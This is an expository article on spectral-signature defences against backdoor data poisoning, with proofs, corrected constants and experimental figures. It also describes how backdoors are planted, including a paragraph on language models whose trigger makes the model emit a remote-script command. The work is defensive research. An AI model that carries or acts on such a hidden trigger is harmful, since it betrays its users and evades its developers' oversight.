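# Spectral signatures: detecting backdoor-poisoned training data from learned representations

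## Backdoor poisoning and the task of finding the poisoned examples

Spectral signatures are statistical traces that deliberately altered training data can leave inside a neural network. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) described these traces in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* and used them to find and delete the altered data, as a defense against backdoor attacks. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a trained model give an output chosen by an attacker whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. One way to plant a backdoor is to add a small number of doctored examples, called poisoned examples, to the training data.

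The word "backdoor" comes from computer security, where it means malicious code that lets an intruder in, for instance with a secret password. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) compare the two kinds of backdoor in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. In both cases, the system behaves normally for everyone else, and only the attacker knows how to trigger the backdoor. A backdoor in a neural network is harder to find because the hidden rule is stored in the same learned parameters the model uses for its legitimate task, rather than in a separate line of code.

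### How a few images teach a hidden rule

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs for testing image classifiers. Its training set has 5,000 images in each of ten classes, including birds and planes. Suppose an attacker copies 250 pictures of planes, turns one pixel near the bottom right of each copy grey, labels the copies "bird" and adds them to the training set, making it half a percent larger. The grey pixel is the trigger, and "bird" is the target label, the class the attacker wants the classifier to assign to images with the trigger.

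Training adjusts a network's weights to make its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The shape of the object doesn't help the network fit the "bird" label on the 250 poisoned images, since thousands of other pictures with wings and a fuselage are labelled "plane". But the 250 images all have the grey pixel, which ordinary plane images lack. A large network can fit every label by learning to predict "bird" when this pixel is present, in addition to what it learns about real birds and planes. This extra rule rarely conflicts with the others, because few clean images have an isolated grey pixel in that spot.

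Tran and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of triggers and pairs of classes. A network trained on clean data classified 92.67% of the ordinary test images correctly, and the backdoored networks in their main results classified between 92.17% and 92.87% correctly. The attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that receive the target label, ranged from 74.2% to 99.8% with 250 poisoned images and from 89.8% to 99.9% with 500. The lowest rate in both ranges came from the same attack, which had "bird" as its target. A clean network labeled that attack's triggered images as birds 1.2% of the time.

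So 250 poisoned images are not always enough, and the attack's success depends heavily on the trigger and the classes. It also depends on the number of poisoned images. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) ran a single-pixel attack of the same kind, which succeeded 63% of the time with 125 poisoned images and 89% of the time with 250.

Testing on clean data cannot expose a backdoor, because the backdoor affects only images that contain the trigger. Trying out possible triggers is also impractical. Even a single-pixel trigger on a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 possible positions and about 16 million possible colours, and an attacker could instead use a shape or a faint pattern. Someone looking through the images labelled as birds would notice the planes, but few owners of large datasets can check every example, and some attackers use poisoned examples whose labels look correct.

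The poison fraction, ε, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of all examples with the target label. Adding 250 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones gives 250/5,250, or 4.8%, and adding 500 gives 9.1%. Tran and colleagues call these attacks 5% and 10% because in their experiments they divide by the 5,000 clean images only. Hayase and colleagues do the same.

### From road signs to language models

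Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the first backdoors in deep neural networks in *BadNets*. They first attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. For each pair of digits, they trained a network to classify one as the other whenever the pixel was present. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered digits, and the error on clean digits rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. They then trained a network on American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. It classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

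In that scenario the attacker trains the model, as might happen when a company outsources training. Chen and colleagues showed later the same year that access to the training data is enough to plant a backdoor. They added about 50 poisoned images to the roughly 600,000 used to train a face-recognition system, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also made backdoors that work in front of a camera, where the system mistakes an attacker wearing a particular pair of reading glasses for someone else.

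Backdoor poisoning has since become a problem for language models too, because developers train them on text that anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and the AI company Anthropic poisoned 0.1% of the training text for a model of 4 billion parameters. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the chosen output was a command that runs a remote script. For 92.7% of triggered prompts, the model produced that command in at least one of 32 attempts. The recorded rate on ordinary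 requests was 0.0%. Later training on clean data did not remove the backdoor.

### What the attacker and the defender can do

A threat model sets out what the attacker and defender each know and control. Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker with full control, including the ability to set the network's weights by hand. Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who can add a few examples but has seen neither the model nor the rest of the data. Tran and colleagues chose a setting between these two. Their attacker has access to the training data, can corrupt it, and knows the network's architecture and training method, but the defender runs the training. This is a sensible setting for judging a filter, because a defence that works here does not depend on keeping the architecture secret.

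The attacker needs the model to keep its accuracy on clean inputs, so that the defender doesn't become suspicious, and to assign the target label to triggered inputs. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) calls these requirements imperceptibility and effectiveness.

The defender starts with little more than a dataset from an outside source, and none of its examples can be trusted to be clean. Hayase and colleagues adopt the same threat model and state explicitly that the defender has no trusted clean data, so they set aside several rival defences, such as retraining a suspect model on trusted data until the backdoor fades. The defender does not know the trigger and cannot assume that it is small. The defender also does not know the target label, so the filter has to examine all ten classes of CIFAR-10 in turn. Researchers keep clean and triggered test images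 to measure how well a defence worked, but the filter does not use them.

The method requires the defender to supply an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, which determines how many images to discard. In an experiment, the researchers know this number because they added the poisoned examples themselves, but a real defender would have to guess it.

### Representations and the directions in which they vary

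A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The list a layer outputs for an image is the image's representation at that layer. In later layers, the representation reflects what the network uses to tell classes apart, which in a backdoored network can include the trigger. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network that activated only when the image contained the trigger.

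In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hayase and colleagues, each image's representation has 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Every image labelled "bird" is then a dot on a sheet of graph paper. In this example, the 5,000 clean birds form a round cloud centred 10 units across and 4 units up, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The 500 planes with the grey pixel form a second round cloud, equally wide, centred 10 across and 9 up. The mean, or balance point, of all 5,500 dots lies 10 across and about 4.45 up, because the small cloud pulls it slightly upward. The difference between the centres of the two clouds, here 5 units straight up, is the mean shift, written Δ.

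Variance measures spread along a line as the average squared distance from the mean in that direction. The combined dots have a variance of 1 horizontally and about 3.1 vertically. The vertical variance is larger because 500 of the dots sit far above the mean. The covariance is a small table that holds the variance along each axis and a measure of how the two coordinates rise and fall together. We can use it to calculate the variance along any slanted line.

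The defender first subtracts the mean from every dot. The direction in which the centred dots vary most is their top singular direction, which is also the top eigenvector of the covariance. In this picture it runs straight up the page, from the birds towards the planes. Along it, the average clean bird lies 0.45 below the mean and the average plane 4.55 above. If the defender squares each dot's distance from the mean along this direction and ranks the dots by the result, nearly all the planes rank highest, even though the defender doesn't know which dots are planes.

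This example favors the method. If the birds had varied more horizontally, with a standard deviation of 3, the top singular direction would have been horizontal and the ranking would have been almost useless for finding planes.

### What the method borrows from robust statistics

Robust statistics studies how to estimate a quantity, such as an average, when a small share of the data is wrong or comes from an adversary. Its simplest lesson is that one extreme value can shift the mean by any amount but barely changes the median. *Robustness Meets Algorithms* traces the field to a 1960 paper by the statistician John Tukey. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes the modern version of the problem, in which an adversary inspects the whole sample and replaces a share ε of it with arbitrary points.

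The median reliably estimates the centre of the data when each example is a single number and only a small fraction are bad, but with thousands of numbers per example, it becomes hard to tell good points from bad. In a bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d dimensions, a typical point lies about √d from the centre, which is 64 when d = 4,096. An adversary who places 5% of the points at distance 64, all in the same direction, moves the mean by 3.2 units, yet none of the bad points is farther out than an ordinary good one. Kamath (2024) writes in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that every method before 2016 either needed computing time that grew exponentially with the dimension or had an error that grew with it.

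Two groups overcame this in 2016, one of which included Jerry Li, who later co-wrote the spectral signatures paper. The central idea, as Diakonikolas and Kane explain it, is that outliers can move the mean far only if many of them lie in the same direction, because outliers in random directions largely cancel out. Outliers that line up this way inflate the variance in that direction, so the top eigenvector of the covariance reveals them. An algorithm can discard points that lie too far out along this direction, recompute the covariance and repeat. A year later, *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) cut the amount of data that such methods need and showed them working on both real and synthetic data.

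Tran and colleagues applied robust statistics to a single class of training images, treating the clean birds as the majority and the triggered planes as the outliers. A statistician estimating a mean can leave harmless outliers in place, but a defender has to remove the poisoned examples themselves, because a model trained on enough of them will learn the backdoor again. The guarantees of robust statistics also depend on assumptions about the clean data, for instance that it follows a bell-shaped distribution. Khaddaj and colleagues object that nobody has such a description of photographs. They pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Hats then worked as a trigger for "cat", and a hat looks like any other natural feature of a photograph.

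The 2018 spectral signatures method looks for poisoned images in the network's learned representations, where training may have separated them from the clean images. The defender trains a network on the entire suspect dataset and extracts each training image's representation from a late layer. Within each class, the defender scores the images by their squared distance from the mean along the top singular direction, removes those with the highest scores, and trains a new network on the rest.

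## Why training separates poisoned from clean representations

The filter can work only if the network represents poisoned images differently from clean images with the same label. A one-pixel trigger makes only a tiny difference to the input, changing three of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image (three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels). Tran and colleagues argue that training enlarges this difference, because a classifier's representations come to emphasise whatever helps predict the labels.

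The last layer of a classifier turns the representation into a score for each class. While the network still classifies a plane with the grey pixel as a plane, each training step adjusts the weights to raise the bird score and lower the plane score. The pixel is the best evidence for the "bird" label on these images, so training strengthens the network's response to it until that response outweighs the evidence for a plane. By then, the representations of the poisoned images share a large component that those of real birds lack.

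This is still the usual explanation, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) gives it in nearly the same terms, but Tran and colleagues offer it as an intuition. Their theorem assumes two groups whose averages are already far enough apart, and does not show that training will produce such groups. The argument also has a gap, because the "bird" label forces the network to give triggered planes a high bird score but doesn't force it to represent them differently from real birds. If a network gave triggered planes exactly the same representations as birds, the backdoor would work and there would be no spectral signature.

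The idea that training on the poisoned images' labels separates their representations from clean ones is a hypothesis, and some results would count against it. If raw pixels separated poisoned from clean images just as well, training would not be needed to explain the separation. The labels could not be the cause if poisoned images formed the same cluster in a network trained without them. The hypothesis also predicts a weaker spectral signature in a network that has barely learned the backdoor.

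### Raw pixels against learned representations

Tran and colleagues calculated three statistics from both the pixels and the learned representations of 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned training images: the length of each vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), its projection on a random direction, and its projection on the top singular direction. Only the projection of the representations on their top singular direction separated the two groups clearly.

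| Statistic | Raw pixels | Learned representations |
|---|---|---|
| Vector length | Too much overlap | Some separation, but substantial overlap |
| Projection on a random direction | Too much overlap | Too much overlap |
| Projection on the top singular direction | Too much overlap | Clear separation |

Raw pixels don't separate poisoned images from clean ones because photographs vary so much. A dark photograph and a bright one differ in almost all of their 3,072 values, and this kind of variation determines the top singular direction, while a backdoor trigger of one grey pixel hardly affects it.

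A random direction fails even on the representations, because it is unlikely to point near the mean shift. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the shift's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the shift's length. Vector length works a little better. In the graph-paper example, the centre of the bird cloud is 10.8 units from the origin and the centre of the plane cloud is 13.5, so measuring length reduces a gap of 5 units to 2.7. In a real representation, thousands of other numbers also add variation to the length.

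The comparison shows that the trained network separates poisoned images from clean ones, but it doesn't show that the trigger caused the separation. It has no control network trained on clean data, and there is a simpler explanation. The poisoned images are planes labeled as birds, and any network that can tell planes from birds will represent the two differently, so the poisoned images might stand out just because they have the wrong label.

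### Evidence that learning the trigger matters

The removal results of Tran and colleagues suggest that wrong labels don't fully explain the separation. If they did, a network that ignored the trigger would be an excellent detector, since it would represent the poisoned images as ordinary planes. Instead, their filter generally missed more poisoned images when the attack was less successful. It missed 57 of 250 in an attack that succeeded 74.2% of the time, 24 of 250 in one that succeeded 83.3% of the time, and at most five in any attack on the same type of network that succeeded more than 95% of the time. The relationship is loose, as the filter missed only one poisoned image in an attack that succeeded 87.8% of the time. The attacks also differed in their triggers and classes, so the comparison is not a controlled test.

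Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested the role of labels more directly in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with two attacks. One added a patch to images and gave them wrong labels, while the other, a label-consistent attack, poisoned images that already belonged to the target class. They then trained networks on each dataset with and without labels. For training without labels, they used SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. The poisoned images formed a separate cluster in both attacks when the network was trained with labels, but lay among images of their true class when it was trained without them.

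The label-consistent result is hard to attribute to wrong labels, because the poisoned images in that attack are labelled correctly. The SimCLR experiment both removed the labels and altered the images heavily. Huang and colleagues note that these alterations damage the trigger, so the missing labels may not be the only reason the cluster disappeared. Their evidence also consists of two-dimensional maps, which show which images are neighbours but not whether a single direction would separate poisoned images from clean ones.

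Khaddaj and colleagues measured how a network's response to a trigger grows with the amount of poison in its training data. They put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed the labels of those images, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the dataset. The more poisoned images a half contained, the more strongly the networks trained on it favoured the target label on other images with the square. The networks' outputs on clean images did not change. We should expect this if the square is useful evidence of the label and networks learn to use it.

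Further experiments tested whether the trigger was the strongest feature in the data, meaning the feature for which adding one more training example that contains it changes the model's output most. In seven of eight attacks, the estimated strength ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, it did so only 60.9% of the time, because each half of the training data used for the estimate already contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference. Using subsets of 30% of the data instead raised the figure to 99.3%.

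Training also strengthens useful features that nobody planted, so a strong learned feature does not prove that the data was poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label the photograph "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

### A simplified model of feature learning

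How much does it matter that a network learns its own features? Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, answer this exactly for a very small model. The inputs form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. The attacker takes a share π of one class, moves those points a distance α in a fixed trigger direction, and gives them the other label. The two classes are equally large, so when π is small it is nearly the same as the poison fraction ε. The model is a single neuron:

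f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second depends on the square of the input's position along a direction u, which represents a learned feature, and β sets the strength of that dependence.

In a model with frozen features, β is zero. The poisoned points tilt w slightly, by an amount proportional to πα, and a triggered input lies a distance α along the trigger direction, so the trigger changes the output by an amount proportional to πα². If u instead adapts to detect the trigger, β is still zero on clean data, but poisoning gives it a value proportional to πα², creating a trigger detector that the clean model lacks. The squared feature of a triggered input is about α², so the effect on the output grows as πα⁴.

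To keep the same success rate with a hundredth of the poisoned examples, an attacker needs a trigger ten times stronger against frozen features, but only about 3.2 times stronger against learned features. On data simulated from the statistics of handwritten digits, with π at 1% and α at 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it. Seddik and Seddik also trained larger networks with and without feature learning, and those that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction.

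The exact results assume that u already points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. When u was learned in training instead, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. The model supports the claim that training amplifies a trigger, but it doesn't show whether images with the trigger will stand out from clean images in a real network.

### When the network learns the trigger

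Because a trigger predicts the label so well, we might expect a network to learn it early. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reported that, in all nine attacks it tested, the training loss (a measure of how badly the model fits the labels) fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones in the first few passes through the data. It fell faster still for stronger attacks and higher poisoning rates.

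Later work found that networks don't always learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. In *BackdoorBench* (2024), the loss on poisoned examples usually fell faster, but in some attacks with a simple patch it fell more slowly, even though the finished backdoor worked well. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) also found that networks learn some kinds of poison faster than clean data and others more slowly. Amplification doesn't depend on learning speed, because the filter uses the representations at the end of training, when what matters is how strongly the network responds to the trigger.

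### Which layer to use

The main 2018 experiments used a ResNet, a common type of image classifier built from residual units, which are small groups of layers whose output the network adds to their input. No layer of an ordinary ResNet is designed specifically to summarise the image, so Tran and colleagues tried several. The filter removed the backdoor at many of the later layers, which respond to more complex features than the early ones. Tran and colleagues reported results for the second-to-last residual unit because the filter removed the most poisoned images there on average. A defender could not choose a layer this way without knowing which images were poisoned, but the exact choice seems to have mattered little because many later layers worked.

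The filter also failed when applied directly to the pixels. The signal was too weak even without data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts images during training and could have obscured the signal by moving the trigger around.

Deeper layers do not always separate triggered images from clean ones better. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) ran six attacks on two image datasets and two types of network. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the representations of clean and triggered images and the average representation of clean images in the target class. The gap between the two groups was widest in the second half of the network, but not always at the layer just before the final classification layers, which is the layer most defences use. Clean images moved towards their class average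 first, and triggered images followed once the trigger took effect. In a traffic-sign network with a patch trigger, the two groups had become similar by the last layer before classification. This is close to the case in which the representations of triggered images cannot be distinguished from those of the target class.

The best depth also depends on the trigger. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, looked for the depth at which a trigger shifts every image's representation in roughly the same way. They ran 100 images through each network with and without the trigger, averaged the differences, and subtracted that average from the representations of triggered images. If the shift is consistent, this should restore the correct label. For a patch on CIFAR-10, subtracting after the first layer raised accuracy on triggered images from 5% to 91%. For a trigger that slightly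 warps the whole image, accuracy was 13% with subtraction after the first layer and 90% with subtraction in the middle of the network. For an attack with a different pattern on each image, accuracy was 22% with subtraction one block before the end and 88% after the last block.

A consistent shift can still be too small to detect, like the grey pixel in the raw images, so these results don't mean that a filter should look for patches in the first layer. The shift from a patch is consistent from the start, and the later layers only have to enlarge it. For a warp or an image-specific pattern, they have to create a consistent shift first.

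Something similar happens in vision transformers, newer networks that cut an image into patches and pass information between them. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) calculated the average shift that the trigger caused in the network's representations, then edited the weights so that the network could no longer write to the direction of that shift. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. A single direction therefore accounted for most of the backdoor's effect. Faint triggers spread over the whole image reached the network's summary of the image in earlier layers than fixed patches did, and for a given attack the pattern was similar across datasets and poisoning rates. Finding the direction required knowing the trigger, so a defender could not copy the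 procedure.

### A detector that has to learn the backdoor

If amplification is the right explanation, the defender has to let the first network learn the backdoor before looking for the poisoned images. Training without labels, as Huang and colleagues did, can prevent the network from learning the backdoor, but the poisoned images then no longer form the cluster that the filter detects.

A defender can therefore miss poisoned data if the attack fails on the network used for detection. Tran and colleagues found consistent results in repeated runs where the network had learned the backdoor, which they defined as a success rate of about 90% or more. They also tested VGG, an older type of image network. In many cases 250 poisoned images were not enough to plant a backdoor in it, though that number usually sufficed for the ResNet. A defender who used such a VGG network as the detector might find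 little to remove, and then pass the data on to someone whose network learns the trigger.

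## How a small shifted group turns the top singular direction

Tran and colleagues prove that, among images with the same label, a threshold on the distance along the top singular direction separates nearly all the poisoned images from nearly all the clean ones if the shift between the two groups' means is large enough. The required shift depends on the poison fraction and on how much the representations vary within each group. The formula behind the proof helps predict when the filter should start to fail.

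### The covariance of a mixture

Let D be the distribution of the clean representations with a given label, with mean μ_D and covariance Σ_D. Let W be the distribution of the poisoned ones, with mean μ_W and covariance Σ_W. All the images with that label together follow the mixture

F = (1−ε)D + εW

whose mean is μ_F = (1−ε)μ_D + εμ_W. The mean shift is Δ = μ_D − μ_W. The clean group's mean lies εΔ from the mixture mean, and the poisoned group's mean lies (1−ε)Δ away on the other side. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, ε is 1/11, so the poisoned centre is ten times as far from the overall mean as the clean centre.

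The covariance of F averages the squared deviations from μ_F. A clean image's deviation is its deviation from its own group's mean plus the constant εΔ. Deviations from a group's own mean average to zero, so the cross terms vanish and the clean images contribute Σ_D + ε²ΔΔᵀ on average. By the same reasoning, the poisoned images contribute Σ_W + (1−ε)²ΔΔᵀ. The symbol ΔΔᵀ stands for the table of all products of two entries of Δ, which adds a variance of (u·Δ)² along any direction u of length 1. Weighting each group by its share gives

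Σ_F = (1−ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ

because (1−ε)ε² + ε(1−ε)² simplifies to ε(1−ε).

The first two terms are the variation within each group. The third comes from the difference between the groups' centres, and it adds variance only in directions with some component along Δ. In the graph-paper example of birds and planes, it adds 0.083 × 25, or about 2.1, to the vertical variance, raising it from 1 to 3.1.

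The third term can also be written using m, the distance by which the poisoned images move the overall mean. Since |Δ| = m/ε, the term adds a variance of m²(1−ε)/ε along Δ, which is ten times m² when ε is 1/11. The added variance is this large because a small group must lie far from the mean to move it, and variance depends on the square of that distance.

Jerry Li teaches this central idea of robust statistics in the University of Washington course *Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2025), and its *Lecture 4* (2025) proves a version in which an adversary can delete good points as well as add bad ones. A small top eigenvalue therefore guarantees that the mean is nearly right, but the data can still contain poison, because a few poisoned images can plant a backdoor while barely moving the mean.

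Removing outliers along the top eigenvector is older than this work, and Diakonikolas and Kane trace it to research on learning a linear classifier from maliciously corrupted examples. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) describes a simple modern filter that scores points by the same squared projection Tran and colleagues use. Because that filter runs repeatedly, each round only has to remove more bad data than good. Tran and colleagues rank the images once, so they need a stronger condition.

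### What counts as separable

Let v be the top singular direction. Tran and colleagues call D and W ε-spectrally separable if there is a threshold t such that, measured along v, less than a fraction ε of the clean images lie more than t from μ_F, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images lie within t of it.

They write that removing the top share ε of points is then essentially guaranteed to remove all of W, but the definition guarantees less. With 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, it allows up to 454 clean images beyond the threshold and up to 45 poisoned images inside it. If those 454 clean images had the highest scores, discarding the top 500 images would remove only 46 poisoned ones. A defender would have to discard the top 909 to be sure of leaving at most 45 poisoned images. This is a worst case, and in real data clean images seldom fill the top ranks this way when the groups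 are far apart.

### From a gap to a threshold

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean. If a quantity has variance s², at most a share s²/t² of its values lie more than t from the mean. Each such value adds more than t² to the sum of squared deviations, so if a larger share lay that far out, the variance would exceed s². The inequality assumes nothing about the distribution's shape, so its bound is loose. It allows up to 11% of values to lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, whereas a normal distribution has only 0.3% there.

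Suppose neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction ε of each group then lies more than σ/√ε from that group's centre along any direction. For 500 poisoned images, σ/√ε is about 3.3σ.

The filter measures distance from the mixture mean, so the proof has to translate these bounds. Let a be the distance between the two centres along the chosen direction, |v·Δ|. The clean centre lies εa from the mixture mean, so all but a share ε of the clean images lie within εa + σ/√ε of it. The poisoned centre lies (1−ε)a from the mixture mean, so all but a share ε of the poisoned images lie at least (1−ε)a − σ/√ε from it. A threshold fits between the two distances if

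(1−2ε)a > 2σ/√ε.

This corresponds to Lemma 3.2 in the paper, except that the printed proof drops the factor (1−2ε) and asks only for a > 2σ/√ε.

### Why the top direction leans towards the gap

Δ is the ideal direction for separating the groups, but the defender doesn't know Δ and has to use v. The remaining step, Lemma 3.3, shows that v has a large component along Δ when the shift is large.

By definition, no direction has more variance than v. The direction of Δ has a variance of at least ε(1−ε)|Δ|², from the third term of the covariance alone, so v has at least this much too. The variance along v is also at most σ² + ε(1−ε)(v·Δ)², since the variation within the groups can contribute no more than σ². Putting the two bounds together gives

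ε(1−ε)|Δ|² ≤ σ² + ε(1−ε)(v·Δ)²

and therefore

(v·Δ)² ≥ |Δ|² − σ²/(ε(1−ε)).

If v were perpendicular to Δ, the left side would be zero. That is impossible once |Δ|² exceeds σ²/(ε(1−ε)), because ordinary variation is then too small in every direction to keep v perpendicular to Δ. This argument requires a shift of more than about 3.5σ with 500 poisoned images, 4.7σ with 250, and 6.5σ with 125.

Lemma 3.1 combines these steps. It states that D and W are ε-spectrally separable whenever

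|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

### Checking the constants

As printed, Lemma 3.3 states only that (v·Δ)² is at least 2σ²/ε, but Lemma 3.2 requires 4σ²/ε. With the smaller value, the bound on the share of poisoned images inside the threshold would be 5.8ε instead of ε. However, the proof of Lemma 3.3 establishes the larger value, because when |Δ|² is 6σ²/ε and ε is below one half, subtracting σ²/(ε(1−ε)) leaves more than 4σ²/ε.

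The missing factor (1−2ε) matters more. With it restored, a squared shift of Kσ²/ε is enough if

K > 4/(1−2ε)² + 1/(1−ε).

The right side is 5.4 for 125 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones and 5.9 for 250, so the published constant of 6 is enough for both. It rises to 7.1 for 500 poisoned images and 7.4 at ε = 0.1. A constant of 8 is therefore enough for every poison fraction up to 0.1, while the corrected argument supports 6 only up to about 0.05.

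Tran and colleagues say that their constants are somewhat arbitrary and that they did not try to optimise them. The correction changes little when the poison fraction is small, but it matters near one half, which the lemma as printed still covers. There the two centres lie on opposite sides of the mixture mean at almost equal distances, so squared distance from the mean cannot reliably rank one group above the other.

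With the published constant, the required shift is √(6/ε) times σ:

| Poisoned images added to 5,000 clean ones | Poison fraction ε | Required mean shift |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.1% | 8.1σ |
| 250 | 4.8% | 11.2σ |
| 125 | 2.4% | 15.7σ |

The corrected constant raises the first figure to 8.8σ. Halving the number of poisoned images multiplies the required shift by about 1.4, so an attacker who uses fewer images is harder to catch unless each image produces a larger shift.

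### What σ includes

The lemma assumes nothing about the shape of either group, but σ has to cover the variance in every direction, including variance unrelated to the trigger. A reviewer of the paper by Tran and colleagues objected that the definition assumes a clean class without sub-populations, and gave the example of a "mammals" class of bears, dogs and cats. The definition does permit such a class, but its sub-populations increase σ, so the poisoned images need a larger shift to satisfy the lemma.

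By the mixture formula, if a clean class consists of two equal halves whose centres lie a distance δ apart, the split adds a variance of δ²/4 in that direction. Five hundred poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones add only 0.083|Δ|². The harmless split matches this when δ is just 57% of |Δ|, because at the same separation, a group that makes up half the class adds far more variance than one that makes up about a tenth. Tran and colleagues tested a merged class of cats and dogs, and their filter still worked. This shows that the trigger shifted the representations much more than the difference between cats and dogs did, but the same may not be true of other classes.

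### From distributions to a training set

Lemma 3.1 applies to distributions, but a defender has a finite set of images. Tran and colleagues give a version for samples, Corollary A.2, which raises the constant from 6 to 10, requires ε to be below one quarter, and assumes that no representation lies more than a fixed multiple of the typical distance from its group's mean. If the number of images n is at least on the order of d log n/ε, where d is the number of entries in a representation, the groups are separable in the sample with probability at least 9/10.

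The proof shows that, in a sample of this size, the variance within each group exceeds its true limit, σ², by at most a quarter in any direction. It then applies Lemma 3.1 to the sample with 5σ²/4 in place of σ². This step also needs the corrected constant. At ε = 0.1, multiplying 7.4 by 5/4 gives 9.2, which is still below 10 and leaves a little room for sampling error in the means.

The required sample size is a bigger obstacle. For the 4,096-number representations of Hayase and colleagues and a class with 500 poisoned images, d log n/ε is about 388,000, roughly 70 times the number of images in the class, before multiplying by the constant that the notation omits. The corollary therefore gives no guarantee for CIFAR-10.

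But a defender only has to rank the images in the training set, not draw conclusions about a wider population. Lemma 3.1 holds for any two distributions, so it can be applied directly to the 5,000 clean images and the 500 poisoned ones, with equal weight on each image within its group. Applied this way, the lemma needs no minimum sample size. Having few images can still hurt, because σ is now the largest standard deviation in the actual data, which tends to be higher in a small sample with thousands of dimensions.

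### The recorded shift

Tran and colleagues recorded the figures needed for this calculation in two attacks. One attack labelled planes with a grey pixel as birds, and the other labelled cars with a brown pixel as cats. For each target class, they measured the three largest singular values with and without the poisoned images, and how far the poisoned images moved the overall mean.

| | Birds, with planes as poison | Cats, with cars as poison |
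|---|---|---|
| Top three singular values, clean images | 1,194, 1,116, 968 | 1,017, 892, 878 |
| Top three singular values, all images | 1,613, 1,207, 1,130 | 1,884, 1,031, 914 |
| Movement of the overall mean | 6.19 | 7.34 |
| Mean shift Δ (calculated) | 68 | 81 |
| Largest clean standard deviation σ (calculated) | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Δ in units of σ (calculated) | 4.0 | 5.6 |

Tran and colleagues did not publish the last three rows, which follow from their figures under two assumptions. The first is that each attack used 500 poisoned images. They don't give the number beside these figures, but they report that 250 were too few to plant these two backdoors reliably and that 500 were enough. The overall mean moves by εΔ, so with ε at 1/11, Δ for birds is 11 × 6.194, or about 68.

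The other assumption is that the singular values, which the paper's caption attributes to the covariance matrix, are those of the unscaled matrix of centred representations. Their squares would then be sums over images, not averages. The two largest values for clean birds, 1,194 and 1,116, reappear slightly enlarged as the second and third values for all images, and the same happens with cats. Adding rows to a matrix has this effect, whereas averaging over 5,500 images instead of 5,000 would normally shrink the old values. Under this assumption, σ for birds is 1,194/√5,000, or 16.9.

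The two assumptions also support each other. With only 250 poisoned planes, the same movement of the mean would imply a shift of 130, which alone would produce a top singular value of at least 2,007, higher than the recorded 1,613.

For finite data, the covariance formula becomes a sum of squares. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) splits the total scatter of several groups into the scatter within each group and the scatter between their means. With n_D clean and n_W poisoned images, the part between the means is

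(n_D n_W / n)ΔΔᵀ

where n is the total number of images. For birds and planes the factor is 5,000 × 500/5,500, or 454.5, so the mean shift contributes about 2.11 million along Δ. The square of the top singular value is 2.60 million. If the top direction runs along Δ, the shift accounts for 81% of it, and for cats and cars the corresponding figure is 84%. Without the shift, the variation left in that direction would have a singular value of about 702 for birds, which is lower than all three of the recorded clean values. The shift therefore raised a fairly quiet direction above the main directions in which birds vary.

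If the poisoned planes vary no more than the clean birds do, variation within the groups can explain at most σ² of the variance along the top direction. The rest must come from Δ, so the projection of Δ onto the top direction must be at least 70% as long as Δ.

### Why detection works below the bound

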